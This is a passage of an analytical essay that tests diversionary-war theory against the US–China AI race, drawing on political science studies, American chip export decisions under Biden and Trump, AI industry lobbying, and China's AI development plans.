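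Causation may also run both ways, since a weak leader may be tempted to start a crisis, and the crisis may then make him weaker or stronger. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans assembled data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, with a record for each leader in each year. Following leaders instead of countries links each crisis to the leader who started it. Truman and Eisenhower both held office in 1953, for example, but it was Eisenhower who decided to start a crisis with Guatemala that year.

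Chiozza and Goemans first estimated each leader's risk of losing office and likelihood of starting a crisis from facts such as the leader's age, the type of regime and the number of neighboring countries. They then used the estimated risk of losing office to help explain which leaders started crises, and vice versa. Leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. Those at low risk were roughly three times as likely to start one as those at high risk. On average, a leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in a given year.

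They found no rally around leaders either. Leaders were more likely to lose office when the conditions for starting a crisis were present. Those who won or drew a conflict were more likely to stay in office, but insecure leaders don't seem to seek such victories.

These results also suggest why studies of the economy disagree. Economic growth made leaders more secure, and secure leaders started more crises. But growth also made crises less likely for other reasons, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A researcher who measured only the total effect could easily conclude that the economy didn't matter.

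This is strong evidence against any general habit of diversion, though it depends on debatable assumptions. For instance, Chiozza and Goemans had to assume that a leader's age affects his hold on office but not his readiness to start a crisis, and older leaders may well behave differently abroad. Yearly data are also too coarse to show what leaders do in the last weeks before an election.

### The Falklands and Cyprus

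Statistics reveal little about what leaders were thinking, so case studies are a useful check. In *The Limits of Diversion*, Fravel (2010) chose two cases that diversionary theory should explain easily: Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Argentina's military rulers were unpopular and the economy was in crisis, but almost everyone supported the claim to the islands. If diversion wasn't the motive even there, there is less reason to assume it in cases that fit the theory less well.

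Fravel found surprisingly little support for the theory in either case. Two cases can't show that diversion never happens, and other scholars have treated the Falklands as a diversionary action. Still, the Falklands is probably the most frequently mentioned example, so doubt about it weakens the theory more than doubt about an ordinary case would.

### What defenders of the theory can answer

One answer is that leaders lose office in different ways. A president who loses an election returns to private life, whereas a dictator ousted in a coup may be imprisoned or killed. International conflict barely affects a leader's risk of regular removal, such as an election defeat, but it significantly affects the risk of irregular removal, such as a coup. Starting a conflict abroad to divert attention from trouble at home may therefore make sense for leaders who fear a coup or a revolt, which includes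 some dictators but not American presidents.

Another answer is that foreign governments anticipate this danger and avoid giving an embattled leader a pretext. Leaders at high risk of losing office are indeed less likely to become targets in international crises. Leaders could therefore be tempted to start fights abroad even though few fights occur. This answer is hard to test, because fights would also be rare if leaders felt no such temptation.

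Leaders may also prefer milder measures than force. Shmuel (2024), in *The Consequences of Electoral Uncertainty in Foreign Policy-Making*, combined polling data with records of threats, uses of force and economic sanctions. He found strong evidence that popular leaders avoid risks before an election and that unpopular ones take them in the hope of gaining support. This fits the gamble much better than Chiozza and Goemans's results do. Both findings can be true, because sanctions are less risky than a military crisis and Shmuel looked specifically at the period before elections. His result is also more relevant to AI, since export controls on chips are closer to sanctions than to war.

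Murray thinks diversion may be rare rather than a myth. A leader would need a plausible opportunity, a desperate position at home, no serious obstruction from the legislature, and a willingness to endanger citizens for his own benefit. Most leaders have easier ways to deal with discontent. They can make concessions to their opponents, suppress them in some countries, or just talk.

### Criticising rivals when the economy is bad

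Diversionary cheap talk is diversion by words alone, such as criticising a rival when the economy is bad. Carter (2020), in *Diversionary cheap talk*, looked for it in American foreign policy from 1945 to 2010. She drew 50,000 foreign policy events from 1.3 million New York Times articles. She used software to sort the events by type, based on short summaries of the articles, so she could distinguish hostile words from hostile acts.

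She measured economic trouble with the misery index, which is the unemployment rate plus the inflation rate. When the index rose, presidents criticised foreign countries more, and they aimed at historical rivals, with whom the contrast between "us" and "them" is sharpest. Verbal conflict was absent in only 3% of months, however, so the question is how much harsher presidents become in bad times.

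Democratic presidents used such talk most, and it had the most influence when they did. Carter argues this is because voters outside a Democratic president's core support prefer a tough foreign policy but don't expect one from him, so tough words can change their opinion of him. They already expect toughness from a Republican, so he gains less from tough words. If this still holds, a Republican such as Trump has less to gain from verbally attacking China than Biden had.

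This is the most relevant evidence of diversion for the AI race, but it is hard to interpret because bad economic times and real foreign threats sometimes coincide. In 1980, for example, American inflation was very high, Iran was holding American hostages and the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, had good reason to criticise both countries whatever the misery index was. Statistical controls can only partly allow for such coincidences. The data also come from a newspaper, so they reflect what its editors chose to print as well as what presidents said.

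*Presidents and the Rhetoric of Recessions* compares the major speeches that presidents chose to give during recessions and during periods of economic growth. Presidents gave such speeches more often in recessions, but there was no evidence that they turned to foreign policy to distract people from the economy.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The studies don't identify the same bad times, because inflation can make voters miserable without a recession, as it did in 2022. A president can also criticise a rival more harshly in press conferences and short remarks without devoting more of his major speeches to foreign affairs. If diversionary talk exists, it probably appears more in tone and passing remarks than in major foreign policy speeches. It would then be easy to miss, because a speech on jobs with an extra sentence about China would still count as a speech on jobs.

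### Does discontent make people want confrontation?

Diversion can work through public opinion only if unhappy citizens respond to a confrontation in a way that helps their leader. Researchers can test parts of this with survey experiments, in which they show people different information and compare their answers.

*Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* (Alkon and Logan, 2025) tested this in a survey that showed Chinese nationals multimedia material about two possible sources of discontent, the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. The experiment had strong direct effects, so participants were evidently paying attention, but domestic conditions made no difference to their foreign policy preferences. The result held when the analysis was repeated in hundreds of ways and for many subgroups.

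This counts against the popular assumption that a slowing economy will make people in China demand a more aggressive government. It is weaker evidence about whether China's leaders use foreign conflict to distract from trouble at home. Officials might confront a rival because they believe it will calm the public, even if they are wrong. Alkon and Logan tested whether discontent makes people want a tougher foreign policy, not whether a tougher policy makes discontented people like their government more. Some respondents in an authoritarian state may also hide their real views, though that alone would not easily explain why the material strongly affected other answers.

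In *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu tested whether a Chinese threat brings the two parties together. They surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. One group read nothing about China. The others read a summary of intelligence reports warning that China was building a world-class military, stealing information, subsidising its companies and threatening American technological competitiveness. Only the named source of the warning varied between these groups, and it was either Biden's administration, Trump's administration or non-partisan experts.

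The warning made people in both parties more supportive of tough policies, including higher military spending, less trade and scientific exchange with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. Yeung and Xu estimated the effect for each combination of policy, source and party, and all 24 estimates were positive. Support rose even when the warning came from the other party's president. One strong Democrat who read Trump's version distrusted his administration but wrote, "I do find this report credible".

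Yeung and Xu measured how Democrats and Republicans felt about each other in four ways, including how far people trusted the other party to do what was right for the country, and found no measurable improvement. So a president who talks about a Chinese threat may win support for subsidies or trade limits without winning over people who dislike his party. Yeung and Xu measured views of policies and parties, not the president's approval, so this isn't a direct test of the rally effect. But a large rally seems unlikely if the other party's voters trust his side no more than before.

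The warning was more divisive in a similar experiment that Rachel Myrick ran in 2019. When attributed to Trump's administration, it made both parties tougher on China, but Republicans moved much further, which widened the gap between them. Yeung and Xu think the results differed because the parties largely agreed about China by 2023. That agreement may also have weakened the Democratic advantage that Carter found in data ending in 2010, because voters who expect both parties to be tough have less reason to be impressed by a tough Democrat.

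A more vivid message may have a larger effect. Yeung and Xu report that Schwartz and Tierney (2024) reduced hostility between the parties with a vivid account of the Chinese threat that included images. They also told participants that leaders of both parties agreed about how severe the threat was. A president in trouble can describe a threat vividly himself, but he needs opponents who want him to lose to agree that it is severe. All these experiments also measured people's views soon after they read something, whereas a politician needs the effect to last until they vote.

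### What would have to be true of a technology race

The AI race has little in common with the crises in this research. John Mueller, who first defined rally events in 1970, required them to be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused" and to involve the president directly. A technology race lasts years and consists mostly of companies releasing products and building data centres. For it to produce a rally, voters would have to see Chinese AI as a threat to the whole country, and keep seeing it that way without an attack or a standoff to remind them. A sudden Chinese breakthrough or a serious cyberattack might be dramatic enough to cause a rally, but the rally would probably fade long before the race ended.

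The opposition would also have to stay quiet for much longer than it does in a crisis. Some politicians hold back for the first few weeks of a crisis because they lack information, but they would have years to find fault with a race. They don't have to deny that China is a threat, since they can attack the data centres instead, as many Democrats did in 2026.

The scapegoat version works only if voters blame China for their problems. Their main complaint in 2026 was high prices, which Chinese progress in AI does not obviously cause. The race itself may raise electricity bills, which would remind voters of high prices every month. A leader could avoid this by making technology companies pay for the power or by delaying the costs until after an election.

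The gamble also changes, because a promise to win is easy to make and has no deadline by which a leader can clearly fail. In the inequality, f is then about equal to p. Suppose a secure leader has an 85% chance of keeping office, which rises to 86% if the promise pleases people and stays at 85% if it doesn't. He should make the promise even if it probably won't please anyone, and a weak leader should make it for the same reason. So a promise to win doesn't show that a politician is desperate, although Carter's results suggest that he may repeat it more often, or more angrily, when the economy is bad.

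A leader's desperation starts to matter when the race becomes expensive or dangerous. If he has to impose higher bills on voters or risk a confrontation with China over chips, failure could leave him worse off than if he had never started. The gamble would appeal mainly to leaders with little to lose, unless leaders would also lose support by dropping the promise to win. A test of diversion should therefore check whether weak leaders accept more expense and risk for the race than secure ones do, as well as how often they talk about it.

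Confrontation would also have to help a leader more than the alternatives would. Some early research on rallies found that summits with foreign leaders raised a president's approval as much as threats did. Those studies overstated the size of rallies in general, but the comparison still matters because a president who wants to distract voters from prices can fly to Beijing and negotiate, which is also dramatic and puts him at the centre of the news.

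## Do American promises fit strategic need or domestic interests?

American presidents have serious strategic reasons to want a lead in AI, and Biden restricted American chipmakers' sales to keep it. Trump's record fits strategic need less well. While he was promising to beat China, his administration approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Officials defend these sales as a way to win, but the sales also suited Nvidia and Trump, who wanted good relations with Beijing.

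### What a lead could be worth

The military argument is that AI helps armed forces find targets, plan and react faster than their enemies. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in March 2026 that advanced chips drive "everything taking place on the battlefields" in Iran, Russia and Ukraine. He added that they shape decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Everything" is an exaggeration, but a rival's AI could be dangerous even if it helped with only a few military tasks.

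AI can also find weaknesses in the software and encryption that governments, banks and armies rely on. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put existing systems at risk (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). A country that finds such weaknesses first can repair its own systems and attack those of others, so even a few months' lead might matter a lot.

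The economic argument is about growth and influence. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Mollenkamp that AI would transform the economy as well as national security. He also thinks countries that adopt American AI may take on some American values, whereas China uses data to monitor its citizens and suppress dissent.

Some people make the much stronger claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, will arrive suddenly, and will give lasting dominance to whoever builds it first. AGI means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. If all three parts of the claim are true, coming second is a disaster and almost any sacrifice to win is justified. But if AGI arrives gradually, a rival a few months behind may catch up before the leader can do much with its advantage.

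### A lead of about eight months

According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, a Commerce Department analysis in May 2026 found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was only about eight months behind the best American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had earlier fallen from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

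A narrow lead makes the race look urgent, but it also supports Arbel and Tokson's view that leads in AI don't last. If Chinese companies can usually catch up within a year, a country that gives up safety rules to move slightly faster gets only a short-lived advantage, and the rules may be hard to restore.

Limiting China's supply of chips might preserve an American lead for longer. In April 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) published a statement by its chairman and Mast, just after both had attended a classified briefing by the CIA and other agencies. They said export controls had strengthened America's advantage, and accused China of trying to win through smuggling, remote access to American chips and copying American models. Both men already favoured tighter controls, and the public can't check what the agencies told them. Still, if they are right, a government determined to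 win would be very reluctant to sell China more chips.

### What Biden's officials did

Biden's senior staff seem to have believed much of the strategic case. Journalists reported that every private briefing returned to the subject of China and that officials had designed every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI, according to Transformer.

They also acted on this belief when doing so took business away from American companies. In October 2022, the administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Biden could expect little credit from voters, because few were thinking about AI before ChatGPT came out the following month. In January 2025, he added further licensing requirements for advanced chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. He was about to leave office and had no election left to win.

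Outside groups influenced Biden's policy too, but several of them cared more about the risks of AI than about profits. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former head Eric Schmidt and dominated by industry insiders, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Some of the officials behind the 2022 controls had worked at a Georgetown University research centre that received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and close to Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now renamed, is its main funder.

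### How companies promoted the race

AI companies took up the idea of a race with China early. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. Transformer reports that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Other companies used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. His prepared answer to any proposal to break up Facebook was that doing so "strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces how lobbyists developed this argument. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper that called several competition bills a threat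 to national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to technology companies.

The argument was also wrong about China. While American lobbyists warned that antitrust enforcement would help Chinese companies, the Chinese government was taking tougher antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. It was introducing data protection rules too, although American companies often suggested that their Chinese competitors could use people's data freely.

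In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every proposal, from faster data centre construction to looser copyright limits on training data.

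A company that cites the danger from China to justify everything it wants is probably using it at least partly as a sales argument, though the danger may still be real.

### What the companies got

Military suppliers benefited early. Palantir, which sells data and AI systems to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, won one worth $249 million in 2022. Both had pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the government also sought help from technology companies. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China when he urged them to work with the military.

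Trump later gave AI companies much of what he could deliver without Congress. He revoked Biden's safety order, sped up permits for data centres, and told agencies to buy and use more AI. Congress refused to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race. Biden had also rejected part of the industry's argument. His 2021 order on competition said the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of American ones.

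It is hard to tell how much of Trump's policy came from lobbying. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and several other technology companies each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, but the fund raised $239 million. His appointments probably mattered more. Kratsios, the science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. They may have favoured lighter regulation without being lobbied, and Trump may have chosen them because he already agreed with them.

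Some companies later became more relaxed about state regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI companies, much like laws in California and New York. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that similar laws in several large states would amount to a national standard. OpenAI's main objection to state laws was apparently the inconvenience of complying with many different ones, which is a reasonable business complaint but a much less serious problem than losing to China.

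### The critics and their targets

In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that China isn't racing to AGI. They think the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's investigation, so the essay and the investigation aren't independent evidence.

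This criticism works better against Biden's reasoning than against Trump's. Biden's officials worried about AGI, whereas Krishnan has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". For Trump's advisers, winning means the world uses American chips and software. China could threaten that goal with cheap, good products even if its leaders never tried to build AGI.

Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia calls them "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need American chips and Nvidia sells the chips. But if the industry had simply invented the race for its own benefit, one would expect companies to agree on the race's most important practical consequence.

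Even the critics accept that some people who talk about the race are sincere, and several heads of AI companies later called for a slowdown, which suggests they wanted more than sales. The lobbying record is good evidence that the race is commercially useful, but much weaker evidence that the government would have adopted different policies without the companies.

### A useful phrase in Congress

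Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. The tactic doesn't always work, as the failed ban on state laws shows, but members of Congress still try it. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, cited China's high-speed railways at a broadband hearing to argue for faster American permits.

The phrase lets Republicans present familiar aims, such as less regulation and more fossil fuel, as matters of national security. Dan Cassino, a political scientist who runs a university poll, told Mollenkamp that the race could also make data centres more palatable to Republican voters. But he doubted that people would accept higher energy bills for the sake of national security, since they hadn't done so over the war in Iran.

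Democrats can use the race to call Trump weak on China. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. A White House spokesman replied that Biden had let critical technologies flow abroad and that Trump had the strictest export controls in modern history. Both parties could make these accusations without saying what they would give up to win.

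Andy Barr, another Kentucky Republican, shows that a politician can warn about losing the AI race without supporting a measure meant to help win it. He told a hearing in January 2026 that America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. That month he was one of only two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to vote against Mast's AI Overwatch Act, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China. It had angered Trump's supporters, who thought it undermined his authority, though Barr may have had other objections.

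Most Republicans on the committee supported the bill in a 42 to 2 vote, although it had a prominent opponent in the White House, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had endorsed a social media post that blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff, according to ArcaMax. These Republicans risked annoying the president and his supporters to restrict China. That is a bigger risk than mentioning the race in a speech about coal, so it is easier to believe they are sincere about the race.

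### One aim, two strategies

Biden and Trump both aimed to lead in AI, so the aim isn't personal to either of them, but they chose different strategies. Biden tried to hold China back by limiting its access to chips. Trump's advisers put more weight on selling American technology around the world.

Their beliefs about AGI can explain part of this change. A government that expects a sudden and decisive breakthrough should keep chips away from its rival. If it expects decades of ordinary commercial competition, it has more reason to care about market share. But the advisers changed along with the beliefs. People close to Anthropic and to foundations worried about catastrophic risks had influence under Biden, and venture capitalists and Nvidia had more under Trump. Continuity across administrations is therefore evidence that American presidents generally want to lead in AI, but not that strategic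 need determines how they pursue it.

### What Trump did about chips

Decisions about selling chips to China are the best available test of Trump's commitment to winning the AI race, because that goal can conflict with the interests of powerful American companies. The table compares his administration's main decisions with what chipmakers wanted and with what a government determined to hold China back would have done.

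| Date | What the administration did | To hold China back | What chipmakers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | In effect stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Do the same | Keep selling |
| May 2025 | Scrapped Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports | Keep or replace them | Scrap them |
| July 2025 | Agreed to let H20 sales resume | Keep the ban | Resume sales |
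| November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule on affiliates of restricted companies | Keep the rule | Fewer limits on customers |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Keep refusing | Sell with few conditions |
| By May 2026 | Approved about 880,000 chips out of 3.4 million | Approve none | Approve them all |
| November 2026 | Restricted China's remote use of chips in other countries | Do the same, but earlier | Avoid new limits |
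| Throughout | Banned sales of the most advanced chips | Do the same | Fewer controls |

The administration agreed to the H20 sales just over a week before Trump promised to win the race. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced the suspension of the affiliates rule during a trade truce with China. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, decides which companies may export sensitive technology.

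The largest change concerned Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. Officials had normally blocked its sale to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let them approve sales case by case. A seller had to show that exports wouldn't delay American orders and that China would receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers. The seller also had to get the chips tested in the United States, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

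By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved exports of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, about a quarter of what the companies had asked for, as ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions.

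Sales were smaller than the approvals suggest. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the latest quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

### Why the controls tightened in November

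Companies in China can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the administration restricted this by requiring overseas data centres to identify users from China and several other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It also required more licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

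The new rule followed a scandal. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspected of diverting chips to China. (Nvidia reinstated him eleven days after he resigned.)

The government had known about the problem for much longer. Commerce had started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in 2025 a Republican congressman had introduced a bill to control remote access. Shortly before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. He added that America had a very good relationship with China and that he understood both sides.

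Trump's answer is unusually direct evidence that he was willing to consider good relations with China a reason to wait before closing off a possible supply of advanced chips. The Justice Department had taken over the case, and a criminal investigation may also have slowed the government down. But neither explanation fits well with doing "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026, including a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. An expert quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says Trump might accept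 the measures as part of the annual defence bill because he wants the military spending in it.

### Could selling chips help America win?

The administration defends the H200 sales on strategic grounds. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push China into building its own. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that officials also said the chips were generations behind the latest technology. On this view, America keeps China dependent and earns money for research while saving its best chips for itself.

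Mast disagrees. He told a January 2026 hearing that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Witnesses didn't think the country was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could greatly help China's AI industry and military.

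Strategic arguments and Nvidia's interests can both favour selling, so the details of the sales are better evidence of the motive than the decision to sell. If officials were simply doing what Nvidia wanted, they would have approved more than a quarter of the chips and lifted the ban on the most advanced ones. If they mainly wanted to keep China dependent, their decision to take up to 25% of the revenue is hard to explain, because it gives Nvidia a reason to raise its prices, which would help Huawei. The charge also makes no sense as protection against a military threat, since taking a share of the price does not make a chip less dangerous.

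Officials may have wanted to sell China enough chips to keep it as a customer, but too few for it to catch up. The limit on exports relative to American sales fits this aim. The money and the trade truce would then have been additional reasons to sell. This explanation seems more plausible than officials acting only on strategy or simply obeying Nvidia.

Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, complained that the administration had used export controls as a "bargaining chip" in tariff talks. A trade truce can serve the national interest, because a trade war would hurt American companies and consumers. But a government that trades away limits on AI chips to get a truce doesn't consider winning the AI race its most important goal. Biden also allowed some chip sales to China, but he gave up more business to slow China down than Trump has.

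### Were the promises made in bad times?

If leaders promise to win the race in order to distract voters, they should do so more often when they are unpopular or prices are rising quickly. Trump signed the first AI order of his second term in January 2025, when Gallup put his approval at 47% and annual inflation was 3.0%. By the time of his July promise, his approval had fallen to 37% but inflation was slightly lower, at 2.7%. When he wrote in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, his approval was about 34% and prices were voters' main complaint.

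Two of the three promises therefore came when Trump was unpopular. But the July promise is poor evidence of diversion, because Trump had in effect chosen its date in January, when his approval was ten points higher. His order that month gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which made it due on 22 July, and he spoke the next day.

Three cases would prove little. If a president were unpopular half the time and made promises at random, there would be a one-in-two chance that at least two of three promises fell in unpopular periods, and a one-in-eight chance that all three did. Counting different promises as the main ones could also easily change the result.

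Timing alone can be misleading evidence of a president's motives. Biden introduced his chip controls a month before the 2022 midterm elections, when annual inflation was above 8%, which makes them look like an attempt to distract voters. But they were a technical measure on a subject that few voters followed, and his officials gave the same reason for their AI policy in private as in public. A better test would track how often presidents mention the race each month, as Carter's study did for their criticism of foreign rivals.

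Events abroad don't explain the dates much better. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's safety order, so R1 can hardly have been his reason for revoking it. Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump had been right.

### Growth and share prices

Presidents also like economic growth and rising share prices. American companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and a president can take credit for the construction jobs and for gains in people's savings. This motive is domestic, but it differs from diversion because it doesn't depend on distracting anyone or on a quarrel with China. It also differs from defence, since a president would have the same reason to encourage the investment if China had no AI industry.

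The pursuit of growth explains several of Trump's policies fairly well, including speeding up data centres, opposing regulation and measuring success by market share. It also gives him a reason to allow chip sales to China, since Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers just as it does from American ones. The government's share of the revenue is a small additional incentive. If the full 25% applied to the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's latest quarter, the government would receive $600 million.

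The growth motive may be politically risky, because the people who gain most from rising technology shares aren't necessarily those who pay higher electricity bills. It also overlaps with strategic need, since a richer country can afford a stronger military. A president may sincerely think that what is good for AI companies is good for national security, and often he won't have to choose between them. But growth doesn't explain the ban on selling China the most advanced chips, which Trump has kept even though it costs Nvidia sales.

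## What drives the AI ambitions of China and other states?

China's government has promised world leadership in AI since 2017, mainly to make the country richer and less dependent on foreign technology. Unlike Trump, it has set dates and targets, but it talks less about beating other countries. China's reasons matter for judging the American promise to win, because the strategic case for winning is strongest if China is trying to win the same contest.

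### What China has promised

In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion by 2030.

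China's AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and already above the target for 2030. But a large industry doesn't make China the leading innovator, a goal the State Council defined barely more precisely than Trump defined winning the AI race.

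In April 2025 Xi spoke at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, which had held only one earlier study session on AI, in 2018. In the English version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wants China to "win superiority" in AI. The newsletter Sinocism translates the same phrase as "gain the advantage", which sounds less combative. Xi spoke mostly about how China could achieve this, such as through basic research, advanced chips, software that China controls, and practical uses. He also called for early warning of AI's risks.

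In August 2025, China's State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, its programme for spreading AI through the economy. The council wants the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The United States Studies Centre points out that there is no guidance on how to measure adoption.

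China's reported rate of AI adoption depends heavily on the measure used. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (October 2026) put AI adoption in key industries above 80%. Two weeks later, Xinhua reported that just over 30% of manufacturers, excluding the smallest, had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Officials who can choose which measure to use will probably meet their target.

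### How the wording compares

China's five-year plan for 2026–30 uses more warlike language than its earlier AI documents. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), sees "striking similarities" with Trump's AI Action Plan. Chinese planners wrote of "fierce international competition" and of storming "heavily fortified positions", while Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

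Yet *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a Caixin Global commentary, called the tone of the same Chinese plan "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions are fair, because military metaphors are routine in Party documents and the planners applied them mostly to ordinary industrial goals.

Chinese officials also say less about a race or countering the United States, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* observes. A few days after Trump's speech in July 2025, China published a plan for international cooperation on AI. By November 2026, 38 countries had joined its new AI cooperation organisation as founding members, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). China's emphasis on cooperation may be sincere, but it also helps the country promote itself abroad.

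### Growth and national revival

Scholars often argue that the Communist Party, which can't claim legitimacy from competitive elections, relies on raising living standards and restoring China's standing in the world to justify its rule. AI could help with both. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called AI a "new engine of economic development" when growth was slowing. It also linked AI to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", Xi's slogan for national revival.

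In *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, Liu and Tan (2026) argue that China cares less about global dominance than about "inward-looking self-actualization". They trace this to the traditional ideal of the sage-king, a wise ruler who leads the people towards a better society. They think this tradition makes the Chinese public more willing to let a strong state direct technology. But an old tradition can't easily explain why, by their own account, China's technology policy has changed so much since 1949.

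Liu and Tan also discuss Jinghan Zeng's argument that the central government presents AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. If he is right, even China's talk of foreign threats partly serves a domestic purpose. Zeng thinks this framing could backfire by making the AI industry too inward-looking to lead the world.

The evidence that China wants AI for economic growth is strong, because officials have given this reason for nine years and built their targets around it. It is harder to show that they want growth in order to stay in power, since elected governments want growth too.

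### Self-reliance

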